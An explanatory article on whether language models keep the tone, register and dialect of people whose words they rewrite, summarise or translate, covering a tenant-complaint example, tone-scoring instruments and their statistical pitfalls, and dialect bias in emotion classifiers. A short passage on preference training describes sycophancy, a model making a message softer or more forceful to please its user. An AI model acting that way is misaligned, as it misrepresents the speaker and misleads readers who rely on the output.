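# Do language models keep the tone, register and dialect of the people whose words they rewrite, summarise or translate?

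## What it means to pass on someone's words faithfully

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. People use these programs to polish messages, condense complaints and interviews, translate conversations and turn speech into notes. In each case, the program turns one person's words (the *source*) into a rewrite, summary, translation or transcript (the *output*) that reaches someone else. The output can get all the facts right and still misrepresent the person, for example by making an angry speaker sound calm or a casual one sound formal. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, but they disagree, partly because they mean different things by a faithful output.

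### One complaint, five outputs

Suppose a tenant texts the office that manages her building:

> Heater's been dead nine days and y'all still ain't sent nobody. Real nice. I got a baby in here. Fix it today or I'm calling the city.

Someone checking only for factual accuracy would look for the nine days without a heater, the failure to send anyone, the baby, the demand for a repair today and the call to the city if none comes. Every output below keeps these facts. The changes are in *tone*, meaning the attitude and feeling that wording or voice conveys, or in the variety of English she writes.

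Suppose a tenant writes, "Heater's been out nine days. Nobody's come yet. There's a baby here. Fix it today or I'll call the city." A model *flattens* this message if its rewrite leads a reader to conclude that the tenant is logging a fault and has no particular feelings about it. Flattening shifts both positive and negative expression toward neutral.

*Softening* weakens negative or forceful expression in particular, as in this rewrite of a tenant's message: "Heater's been out nine days and nobody's made it over yet. I got a baby in here, so it'd be good if y'all could fix it today, otherwise I guess I'm calling the city." The office would think she was patient and her deadline was flexible.

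It is hard to tell from an angry message alone whether a tool flattens or softens, so one also needs a happy message from the same tenant. Suppose she writes "Heat's back!! Y'all are lifesavers" after the repair. A tool that turns this into "The heat is working again" flattens, while one that leaves her thanks alone and tones down only her complaints softens.

"Hi all! Day nine without a heater and no visit yet, but I'm sure y'all will fix it today so my baby's warm and I don't have to call the city. Thanks so much!" *Brightening* makes the whole text more positive. The sarcastic "Real nice" has been replaced by sincere friendliness, and the reader would think that the tenant likes and trusts the office.

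*Dramatising*, by contrast, adds emotion or makes it stronger than in the source: "NINE DAYS with no heater and y'all STILL ain't sent nobody!!! I'm scared to death for my baby. I'm begging you, fix it TODAY or I swear I'm calling the city!" The woman who wrote the original was furious but in control of herself. This version makes her sound panicked, and the reader may well discount what she says for that reason.

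The last version is "The heater has been out of order for nine days and you still have not sent anyone. Very nice. I have a baby here. Repair it today or I will call the city." This is *normalising*, which replaces dialect or casual register with the standard or formal variety. The anger and the threat remain, but the reader would guess wrongly how she talks and where she comes from, and might suspect that a lawyer had helped.

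That last version changes both the register and the dialect, which people often confuse. *Register* is the variety of language suited to a situation, from casual to formal. A *dialect* is a rule-governed variety that a region or group uses. "Heater's been dead nine days and you guys still haven't sent anybody" is as casual as the original but no longer in its dialect. "Ain't sent nobody" is grammatical in African American English (AAE) and a number of other English dialects, where a negative verb regularly takes a negative object. Standard American English (SAE), the variety of schoolbooks and news reports, requires "anybody".

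*Affect* is emotion as expressed in text or voice. It has a kind (here anger), a direction (negative) and an intensity. The dramatised version raises the intensity and adds a second kind of emotion, fear. Researchers often reduce affect to a *sentiment score*, a number from a word list or classifier for how positive or negative a text is. With a crude word list, the tenant's "nice" would count as praise. *Intent* is what the speaker is doing with the words, such as requesting, warning, refusing or joking. The tenant is making a demand and backing it with a threat.

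*Tone fidelity* is the degree to which an output conveys the source's affect, register and intent. An output can lose the tone while keeping the facts, as the five versions above do. If an output wrongly gave "nineteen days" but kept every other word, it would still convey her tone perfectly.

### How a model produces an output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the instruction, the source and whatever it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually from among the likeliest), and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

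P(output | instruction, source) = ∏ P(tokenₜ | instruction, source, tokens before t)

A person editing by hand leaves alone whatever needs no change, but a language model writes the whole message again, so "y'all" survives only if it is a probable token at that point. The same calculation produces both tone and content, and no separate step preserves the tone.

Developers adjust these probabilities through *preference training*, which pushes a model toward outputs that people, or a model of their choices, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model is trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on the pairs of outputs. One suspected by-product is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to produce what its user seems to want to hear.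 Sycophancy could make the heater message more forceful if the user is a tenant who wants to sound that way, or softer if the user is a manager who would rather read something pleasant.

### What listeners expect of a relayed utterance

What listeners expect of a report depends on its form. An indirect report can differ a lot from the original words. *The interpretation of [+distal] in demonstratives and complementizers*, a linguistic study of the words "this" and "that", gives the example of Sue, who exclaims "Why is it always raining when I want to go out?" Someone may then properly report that Sue said that it is raining. This leaves out her complaint, but nobody would call the report false.

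Direct quotation raises the expectation of faithfulness, but less than one might think. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990) that someone who quotes is showing what a speaker did, as one might demonstrate a friend's limp, and that a demonstration is always selective. *Metadiscourse as Unquotation* (Shan, 2012) reproduces the page with their main example, in which Alice tells Ben what George said and wants to show only his question and his timidity. Those are the *depictive* aspects, the point of the quotation. George spoke French, but Alice quotes him in English and in her own pitch, which are *supportive* aspects. If she smirks as she quotes, the smirk is *annotative*, her comment on George. Everything else is incidental. Ben is supposed to tell these aspects apart, and Alice helps him by marking what matters. For example, if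 she switched into French in an English conversation, he would know that the French was there for a reason.

*Grammar Is a System That Characterizes Talk in Interaction* points out that the context determines how closely a demonstration must match the original, including whether it keeps the hesitations. Clark and Gerrig's account requires the speaker and listener to agree on which aspects are being demonstrated. A model's output usually doesn't mark these aspects. The clerk who reads the flattened heater message can't tell whether its calm tone is depictive (the tenant was calm) or supportive (the software just writes this way), and the natural assumption is that the tenant was calm.

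Changing someone's words probably misleads readers more when the changed words are in quotation marks. Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013), in *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*, had people read sentences in direct speech ("Joanne said: 'I went out…'") or indirect speech ("Joanne said that she went out…"). Readers remembered the exact wording better after direct speech. They scored 1.88 against 1.55 on d′, a standard measure of how reliably people tell a true match from a false one, and a repeat with another 188 participants found almost the same gap. But they were no quicker to recognise a word for the manner of speaking, such as "rudely"; if anything, direct speech slowed them a little. That result is hard to square with the common view, which *How Quotation Types Shape Classic Novel Reading in Chinese* summarises from other experiments, that direct speech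 engages readers' emotions more than indirect speech with the same content. Still, the memory result suggests that if a summary puts a softened sentence in quotation marks, readers will probably remember the softened words as the speaker's own.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) divides the speaker into three roles. The *animator* produces the sounds, the *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them, and the *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to it. Usually one person is all three, as the tenant is when she types her own text, but somebody who reads out a deposition or interprets a speech acts as animator for someone else. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies these roles to a story in which a woman, Ann, quotes her husband Don. Ann voices the phrase and Don is responsible for it, but Ann also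 takes her own stance on his use of it.

A rewriting tool divides the roles unusually, because the model chooses much of the wording and some of the sentiment while the tenant remains the principal. If the brightened message goes out under her name, she is on record as trusting an office that she does not trust. Goffman also noticed that repeating a person's exact words in a strident pitch can turn them into satire. The dramatised output comes close to that, though nobody meant to mock her.

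Philosophers study intent in their work on *speech acts*, the things people do in speaking, such as promising, warning, inviting and apologising. J. L. Austin distinguished what a sentence means from the *force* with which someone utters it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat, although the content is the same each time. Reports lose force easily. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Speech Acts* calls "She said that she would be more punctual in the future" a perfectly adequate report, although it leaves open whether she promised, predicted or was practising lines from a play. Similarly, "the tenant said that she would call the city if nobody came today" keeps the content but leaves the office unsure whether she was making a threat or telling it her plans.

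Force can also survive without any wording that expresses it. A passenger in a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot" most likely wants the other person to move, though the sentence only describes where that person is standing. A tenant who writes "The heater has not worked for nine days" to a landlord is asking for a repair. So an output can drop the tenant's imperative and still convey a request. The threat is more easily lost, because the reader can't infer it from the context.

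Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed, explains why one demand comes in so many strengths. People have what the theory calls *face*: they want others to approve of them, and they want others not to impose on them. Orders, complaints and threats endanger the listener's face, so speakers cushion them with hedges, apologies, friendliness or hints. How much cushioning an act calls for depends, in Brown and Levinson's formula, on a sum:

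weight of the act = social distance + listener's power over speaker + size of the imposition

Other scholars doubt that the theory fits every culture. Relayed speech involves a more modest idea, that people use wording to manage social distance and readers can infer that distance from the wording. The office would take a bare "Fix it today" to mean that the tenant considers the repair her due, and "it'd be good if y'all could" to mean that she is deferring to the office or asking a favour. Softening her message therefore changes her apparent relationship with the office as well as her apparent mood, which may or may not help her.

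### Whose understanding the output should match

A faithful output could match what the speaker meant, what the original listener would have perceived, or what the new reader needs. A single wording can often match all three, but *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it does not. An American writes a message that refers to her professor by his first name. She means to be polite, and at many American universities the message would seem polite. A model translates it into Japanese and keeps the first name. The Japanese reader finds the message slightly impolite, because Japanese norms discourage using first names for professors.

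A translator who wanted to convey what the student meant would replace the professor's first name with a surname and title. That restores the politeness but hides that the student and professor are on first-name terms, which an American listener would easily have noticed. A Japanese colleague trying to work out how well the two know each other would need the first name, perhaps with a note explaining it.

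Havaldar and colleagues explicitly aim for the style a speaker intends in one language to equal the style a listener perceives in the other. In practice, they score both sides with models that learned from native speakers' ratings of texts, so their "intended style" is the style that a typical native reader would perceive. This hardly matters for most messages, but it might for the tenant's. Suppose the clerk hears "ain't sent nobody" as ruder than she meant it. An output that matches his perception passes the misunderstanding on to the next reader. An output that matches her intent has to sound less rude than her message sounded to him, and the easy way to do that is to put her words into standard English, which conceals how she speaks.

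Fidelity is harder to judge in a summary, which has to leave something out. A maintenance ticket might read, "No heat nine days, baby in flat. Tenant angry, demands repair today or will call city." The ticket omits the tenant's sarcasm and dialect, and only describes the anger. Few people would call this unfaithful, because an engineer deciding which flat to visit first has what he needs. But the same ticket would be a poor record for a housing tribunal judging how the tenant treated the office. Fidelity therefore depends on the task, and a study that counts every lost trace of anger as an error rests on an unstated assumption about what the task is.

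A fairer test compares the model with a *human baseline*, the change that a competent person makes when doing the same task on the same source. A dispatcher who writes tickets all day drops most of the anger too. But how people relay words varies with their purpose and audience. *The use of direct and indirect speech across psychological distance* (Li, Dijkstra and Zwaan, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which people who retold a story to entertain included fewer events and more emotion words than people told to be accurate. In the paper's own experiment, 100 students watched a five-minute film and retold it to an imagined listener. Direct speech made up 55% of the reported speech when the listener was a good friend and 36% when it was a stranger. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to discard 66 other recordings, 45 of them from the friend condition, but its direction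 agrees with the earlier work. A human baseline is therefore valid only for the task and audience it was collected for.

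## How tone fidelity is measured, and how the measures mislead

To say that a model softened a complaint more than a human dispatcher would have, a researcher needs to score the tone of both the source and the output. Different measures of tone respond to different features of a text, so two studies of the same rewriting tool can reach opposite conclusions even if both calculate their scores correctly.

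### What each instrument takes in and returns

An emotion word list treats a text as separate words and counts those in each category. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive and negative sentiment. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) has more than 90 categories, many of which, such as pronouns, aren't emotions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses both to compare essays before and after revision. A third list, VADER, rates each word's sentiment from −4 to 4 and adjusts for negation, intensifiers, capitals and exclamation marks, so "not good" scores below "good". Plain counting makes no such adjustments. A list with "dead" as a negative word and "nice" as a positive one would give the tenant's furious heater message a balance of zero.

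A trained classifier is a model that learns from texts labelled by people, then processes the words of a new text in order and returns a probability for each label, say 0.8 for anger and 0.1 for sadness. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with a reported accuracy of 66%, where guessing would get about 14%, and treats the probability as a measure of how strongly a text expresses the emotion. This is shaky because the probability reflects how clearly the label applies, and "I'm a little annoyed" is clearly annoyance even though it is mild. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, likewise object that the usual classifiers don't measure degrees of style.

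Style scorers get around this by learning from graded ratings. Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate model for each language on native speakers' ratings of politeness, intimacy or formality. Each model returns a number from 0 to 1. On the formality scale, "uh, can i have more details pls?" has a rating of 0.044 and "Could you provide more details, please?" has 0.989. The scorers' typical error (root mean square) on new texts was 0.157 for politeness, 0.183 for intimacy and 0.255 for formality. The politeness figure is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that gave every text the average rating would be off by only about 0.20 to 0.23, the standard deviation of the native Spanish, Japanese and Chinese texts in the study. Such scorers may be fine for averages over hundreds of messages, but the score for any single message is not very informative.

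A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers measure the distance between the source's list and the output's. A large distance shows that something changed but doesn't identify what. Pauli and colleagues illustrate this problem by rewriting a headline about the President of China having lunch with the Brazilian President to make it more positive. In one rewrite, the "Great Presidents" strengthen important ties over lunch. Another keeps most of the original wording but has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady. A measure of similarity to the source will tend to favour the second, which has the facts wrong. On a test set of 500 rewrites, many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgements of whether the content had been preserved.

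Pauli and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two kinds of change. They compute each output token's probability under three instructions to a language model: rewrite the source in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it.

content kept = average of log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

style changed = average of [p_style − max(p_paraphrase, p_repeat)]

"First lady" should be improbable under all three instructions, which lowers the content score. "Great" should be much more probable under the style instruction than under the others, which raises the style score. But the method needs a named target style. A request to make an email more polite names one, but a request for a summary does not, and any change of tone in the summary is accidental.

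Some embeddings aim to capture style alone, but they do worst on text by language models, where they would be most useful for this question. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested how well different measures recognise a given style. Between an easier setting and one with text by language models, the performance of style embeddings fell by 38.3%, that of measures of shared word sequences by 26.7%, and that of language models acting as judges by 11.3%.

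A model judge is a language model that takes a text and a question ("How angry is this, from 1 to 5?") and returns a label or a rating. It can rate anything you can describe in a prompt, which makes it the most flexible instrument and probably the hardest to check.

Human raters answer the same kinds of question, and what they are shown and how they can respond matter. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), raters read an utterance with the dialogue before it and divided a total weight of one among anger, joy, sadness, fear, compassion and neutral. Raters who saw only the utterance, or who had to pick one label, might well answer differently. In *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, 600 people labelled texts, and their accuracy depended on whether their cognitive ability and emotional intelligence suited the property they were labelling.

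### What the statistics can detect

Suppose five messages have sentiment scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model's rewrites of them score −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The furious message now sounds irritated and the delighted one sounds pleased, but the mean is still 0. The correlation between source and output scores is 1, because every output scores exactly half of what its source did. Neither statistic shows that the tone has weakened, but the standard deviation does, falling from 1.41 to 0.71.

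Another common statistic, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), compares two distributions, here the shares of sources and outputs that fall into each category:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ), where m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. If messages scoring below −0.75 count as negative, those above 0.75 as positive and those in between as neutral, the sources are 40% negative, 20% neutral and 40% positive, the outputs are 20%, 60% and 20%, and the JSD is 0.12. Abdulhai and colleagues use words as the categories and compute the JSD between the word frequencies of two drafts, which measures how much the vocabulary changed but does not measure tone directly.

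Here are the same five sources with other things that a model might do to them:

| What the model does | Output scores | Mean shift | Standard deviation | Correlation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tone | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Flattens | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Softens | −1, −0.5, 0, 1, 2 | +0.3 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Brightens | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | +1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.04 |
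| Dramatises | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses every message | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |

The mean shift detects brightening, and the standard deviation detects flattening and dramatising. Softening moves both a little and is easy to mistake for mild brightening, so one has to compute the mean shift separately for negative and positive sources. In the table, softening raises the negative ones by 0.75 on average and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Correlation measures whether the model keeps the messages in order, from angriest to happiest, and is nearly insensitive to the other changes in the table. Havaldar and colleagues' style-alignment score is a correlation between sources and their translations. The JSD is 0 for a model that turns every complaint into praise and all praise into complaint, because it compares the sources as a group with the outputs as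 a group, regardless of which output came from which source.

Normalising may not show up in any of these columns. "Heater's been dead nine days" and "The heater has been out of order for nine days" can have the same sentiment score, so distinguishing them requires a formality scorer or a count of dialect features.

Researchers also count how many texts move from one label to another, for example from negative to neutral. These counts show the direction of change, which the JSD doesn't, but they miss a change from furious to irritated if both are labelled "negative". *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) applies such counts to classifiers that predict an author's traits and finds that the classifiers predict "older" more often after a model rewrites the text. The rewrites may sound older, or the classifiers may handle model-written prose badly and default to one label.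 The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How closely the instruments agree with people

Models agree with people best on whether a text is positive or negative. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, gave 100 sentences to 33 people and seven models, one of them with two different prompts. On a five-point scale, the people's sentiment ratings averaged 3.19 and the models' averaged 3.22. Agreement within each group was 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the researchers had written or adapted the sentences to cover the whole scale, and some, such as "I absolutely love this place!", are easy to rate.

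Sentences from actual reviews are harder to label. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones for 150,030 sentences from film reviews. The labels matched for 71% of the sentences. Under 2% were labelled positive by one and negative by the other, so nearly all the disagreement was over whether a sentence was neutral.

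Word lists do much worse than a fine-tuned classifier or GPT-4o at detecting resilience, empathy and sentiment. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares them by AUC, the percentage chance that a text with a given property scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gets 50. Word lists scored between 65 and 72 on the three properties, while the classifier and GPT-4o both scored 92 or more on all three. Their sentiment scores of over 99 come from financial news, though, and probably don't carry over to angry text messages.

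How closely a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of how well rewrites had turned positive statements negative, or the reverse. In English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for GPT-4, 0.51 for a trained classifier and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In Hindi and Bengali, Llama's correlation was slightly negative. Even the 0.92 overstates GPT-4's ability to judge tone fidelity, because noticing that praise has become complaint is much easier than noticing that fury has become annoyance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports similarly high agreement between model judges and people, 0.80 to 0.88, but again for styles that the rewriter had added on purpose.

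Agreement drops when the task is to name the emotion a text expresses. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash labelled 705 client turns from counselling conversations, and any two of them chose the same label for 65% to 70% of the turns. The models could agree because they make the same mistakes. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compares models with people, and the majority label of three models matched the majority label of three people on 58.1% of passages. All three people agreed with one another on only slightly more passages, but unanimous agreement is a stricter test, so the models are further behind people than the two figures suggest.

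Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four small models repeatedly label 2,000 Reddit comments and correlated the results with the shares of human raters who chose each emotion. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, 0.30 to 0.36 for anger and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. They explain that grateful people write "thanks", while readers have to infer approval. Three of the four models also reported disapproval more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points, which is a problem if they are used to study complaints. The correlations would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included many contested comments. In a quarter of the sample, no two raters agreed, compared with 6% of the full collection.

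Intensity is even harder to measure. Inoshita and colleagues had the same models rate 2,000 sentences for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal, which roughly separates fury from irritation, and dominance, which roughly separates a demand from a request. The model with the smallest average error, Qwen3-8B, also had the weakest correlations. It kept its errors small by staying close to the middle of the scale, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's. If a study used people to rate the sources and this model to rate the outputs, even exact copies would appear to vary only about half as much in tone as the sources.

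Bojić and colleagues also found that models rated emotional intensity lower than people did, averaging 3.19 against 3.44. The averages differed by model, with GPT-4 at 3.43 and GPT-3.5 at 3.00. Newer models may have closed the gap.

People barely agree with each other about sarcasm. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.25 for both the humans and the models, so it is unclear what a good sarcasm score would match. The low agreement may be partly because the raters saw sentences such as "You've really outdone yourself this time" without context. Staff at an office that hasn't sent anyone in nine days, by contrast, have the context to understand "Real nice".

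### Extreme sources drift toward neutral anyway

If a study of softening picks sources because a classifier scored them as very negative, the model's versions will appear softer even if the model keeps the tone perfectly.

Suppose there are 1,000 complaints, of which 900 are mild, with a true tone of −1, and 100 are furious, with a true tone of −2. A classifier that scores tone gets 60% of texts right, scores 20% one point too low and 20% one point too high. A researcher selects every complaint with a score of −2, which gives her 60 of the furious ones and 180 of the mild ones. The average true tone of these 240 complaints is −1.25. A model then rewrites them all and keeps the tone of each exactly. Because the wording is new, the classifier makes new errors, which cancel out on average, so the rewrites have an average score of −1.25. The researcher would wrongly report that the model softened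 the complaints by 0.75 points.

This is regression to the mean. In general, for a rewriter that changes nothing about the tone,

expected output score ≈ mean + reliability × (source score − mean)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in tone. With a mean of 0 and a reliability of 0.5, sources at −2 come back at −1 and sources at 2 come back at 1, just as they did in the flattening example. A control group of exact copies wouldn't reveal the problem, because a classifier normally gives the same words the same score. Noise also lowers correlations. With a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect rewriter would have a correlation of only about 0.5 between source and output scores, so a middling correlation doesn't by itself show that a model lost anything.

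### Percentages of unequal groups

A model can turn a larger share of negative messages neutral than of neutral messages negative, and still leave a collection more negative overall. Suppose it rewrites 100 negative messages and 900 neutral ones, turning 30% of the negative ones neutral and 5% of the neutral ones negative. Then 30 messages become neutral and 45 become negative, so the collection ends up with 115 negative messages. The percentages are what someone needs if she wants to know what will happen to her angry email, but the counts matter more to a manager who reads all the messages.

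The full figures from Messerschmidt and colleagues show how this plays out in real data:

| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 (82.6%) | 7,203 (16.8%) | 230 (0.5%) |
| Neutral | 14,408 (25.1%) | 39,082 (68.0%) | 3,990 (6.9%) |
| Positive | 2,505 (5.0%) | 15,601 (31.3%) | 31,661 (63.6%) |

There were twice as many shifts from neutral to negative as from negative to neutral, although the rate was only about one and a half times as high (25.1% against 16.8%). The counts differ more than the rates because the neutral group is larger.

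The table compares the labels that people and GPT-4o gave to the same sentences. People labelled 29% of them negative and 33% positive, while GPT-4o labelled 35% negative and 24% positive. A study that used human labels for its source texts and GPT-4o's labels for the outputs would therefore find a shift towards negative tone even if the outputs were verbatim copies. To avoid this error, studies have to score sources and outputs with the same method.

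### Emotional words are not the same as emotion

Rewriting "Fix it today or I'm calling the city" as "It'd be good if y'all could fix it today" removes a threat. Scoring both sentences with a word list might show only a slightly more positive tone, because the first is forceful but has no obvious emotion word, and the second contains "good". Irony and negation cause similar errors in the other direction.

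Different measures of tone can make studies seem to contradict each other. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether essays took a side on whether money leads to happiness, and found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on a model. They also used the NRC list and found that models' revisions of essays about self-driving cars contained more emotional words, both positive and negative. These were different essays, but both results could easily be true of a single text. For example, "Money brings joy and security, yet greed and fear often follow" takes no side but contains several emotional words.

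A model can also raise the density of emotional words without adding any. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models cut many pronouns and determiners (words like "the" and "this"). If a 100-word text with 5 emotional words loses 8 of these small words, the density rises from 5% to 5.4%. That increase of nearly a tenth is too small to explain the increases of more than a third in positive words that the researchers report.

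Better tools make related mistakes, and can misread a grim topic as a negative attitude. In the film data, one reviewer praised a powerful commentary on how governments lie. People rated the remark as positive, but GPT-4o rated it as negative, perhaps because lying is bad.

### Dialect, culture and what the author felt

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, asked twelve people to label 875 tweets for emotion. For tweets with many features of African American English (AAE), they counted only the labels of three African American raters who speak it. They then compared the output of emotion classifiers with these labels. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 25% of those with few or no AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini's rate of false anger was 2.8 times as high on AAE, and it missed joy four times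 as often. The exact rates call for caution because a single person labelled about a quarter of the AAE tweets, and the researchers counted an emotion as present from a SpanEmo score of only 0.05. The gap between the dialects is harder to dismiss, since the same threshold applied to both.

In studies of rewriting, this can make a change of dialect look like a softening of tone. A model might rewrite 100 AAE messages, none of them angry, in standard English. If SpanEmo flags anger at the same rates as in Dorn's tweets, it will label 60 messages angry before the rewrite and 25 after it, even though only the dialect has changed.

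Human readers from outside a community make such errors too. According to research cited by Dorn and colleagues, White audiences may hear "You're a fool" as an insult, while African Americans often use it playfully among themselves. On most emotions, including anger and joy, the better models agreed more with raters who don't speak AAE than with those who do. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compared how often each method assigned traits such as anxiety and trust to authors of different races, and found the largest racial gaps with LIWC and the smallest with GPT-4o. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a method is more accurate, because the groups may really differ in these traits.

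Even readers who share an author's background often disagree with the author about which emotions a post expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions, and then had other people and language models label the same posts. They measured the match with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader misses an emotion the author chose or names one the author didn't. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, other readers scored 0.28 and language models scored 0.40. The models scored higher because they identified more of the authors' emotions, not because they were right more often when they named one. Low scores are expected with so many labels, but a classifier that agreed perfectly with human readers would still often be wrong about the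 author.

### What helps

A human baseline removes several of these problems. If competent people rewrite the 240 complaints from the example above and their versions also average −1.25, the drift from −2 comes from the selection and the classifier. A model whose rewrites average −1 has then softened the complaints by 0.25 points relative to people, not by a full point. A baseline also makes it possible to interpret scores that mean nothing on their own. When the students whose essays Abdulhai and colleagues used revised their own drafts, the word-frequency JSD was around 0.2 to 0.3, so a model that scored 0.25 would be changing word frequencies about as much as the students did. But a baseline won't correct a measure's bias against a dialect if the human editors keep the dialect and the model doesn't.

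Scoring the whole sample avoids regression to the mean. Across all 1,000 complaints, a perfect rewriter leaves the average at −1.1 and the spread unchanged, because about as many mild complaints are mistakenly scored as furious after rewriting as before. Real flattening would shrink the spread. A researcher who cares mainly about extreme messages can select them with one instrument and measure the change with another, provided the two don't make the same errors.

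The original speaker is the best authority on what she meant. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* compares emotion scores with the frustration that the disputants themselves reported. But the speaker is a poor judge of the output, because she knows how angry she was and may read that anger into a flat sentence. It seems best to ask her about the source and ask fresh readers what the output conveys. If she isn't available, raters who speak her dialect are a reasonable substitute.

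Using several measures helps only if they make different errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues combined their three best automatic measures of sentiment change in English, the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.67, for the best single measure, to 0.69, even though they had tuned the weights on those same ratings. Disagreements between measures are often more useful than their average. If a word list shows more emotion and a judge finds less, somebody should read the texts. Scores with the same name may not be comparable. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) finds that an emotion label can mean different things in different datasets, so two classifiers that both return "fear" may have learned to detect different things.

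## Rewriting experiments: the same text before and after a model

A researcher can measure how a model changes tone by having it rewrite a text and then scoring both versions. The author, topic and occasion stay the same, so any difference comes from the rewrite or the scoring. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. Tweets became more neutral in one, while student essays ended up with more emotional words in the other.

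### Tweets and reviews drift toward neutral

For *Echoes of Authenticity* (PNAS Nexus, February 2025), Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and scored the sentiment of both versions with the word list VADER. According to *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Warwick Business School, positive tweets became less positive, negative tweets became less negative, and the scores varied less overall. The negative tweets moved further toward neutral, which raises the average score even if no tweet becomes more cheerful.

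ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports that the researchers found the same drift in Amazon product reviews as in the tweets about climate change, with several prompts and several versions of the model. It persisted when the prompt told the model to keep the original sentiment, so users can't count on "keep my tone" to work. Neither account gives the size of the shift, so it's unclear whether furious tweets came back irritated or nearly neutral. The models are also old by now, since IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* covered a first version of the study in October 2023.

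The narrower spread of scores is better evidence of flattening than the milder scores of the angriest tweets, because regression to the mean alone could make those tweets look milder. The main way the spread could narrow without flattening is if VADER makes smaller errors on tidy, model-written sentences than on tweets.

Some of the flattening may come from changes to punctuation and capitals. VADER gives "This is a DISGRACE!!!" a stronger score than "This is a disgrace", so a model can lower a tweet's score through ordinary copy-editing, without replacing a word. Most readers would probably find the second version calmer too, so the measured change isn't an error.

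These shifts matter to anyone who uses tweets to study public opinion. ScienceBlog reports that when the researchers repeated earlier work on climate sentiment with rephrased tweets, the results differed notably from those for the originals. Some researchers now rephrase tweets on purpose. *Identifying Public Response Topics*, which analyses replies to US health officials' tweets about COVID-19, uses a model to clean up the replies so that they are easier to sort by topic, and warns that this may soften them.

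Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. One is to train a predictive model that estimates the original sentiment from the rephrased text. In the simplest case, where a rewrite preserves a fixed share *k* of each tweet's distance from the average, the estimate would be

original score ≈ average + (rephrased score − average) / k

If *k* is 0.5, you double the distance. That also doubles any error in the score, and it makes a mild tweet that a person wrote without help look angry. So the method works best when researchers know which tweets a model has rewritten. It doesn't help people who have already read the flattened tweet.

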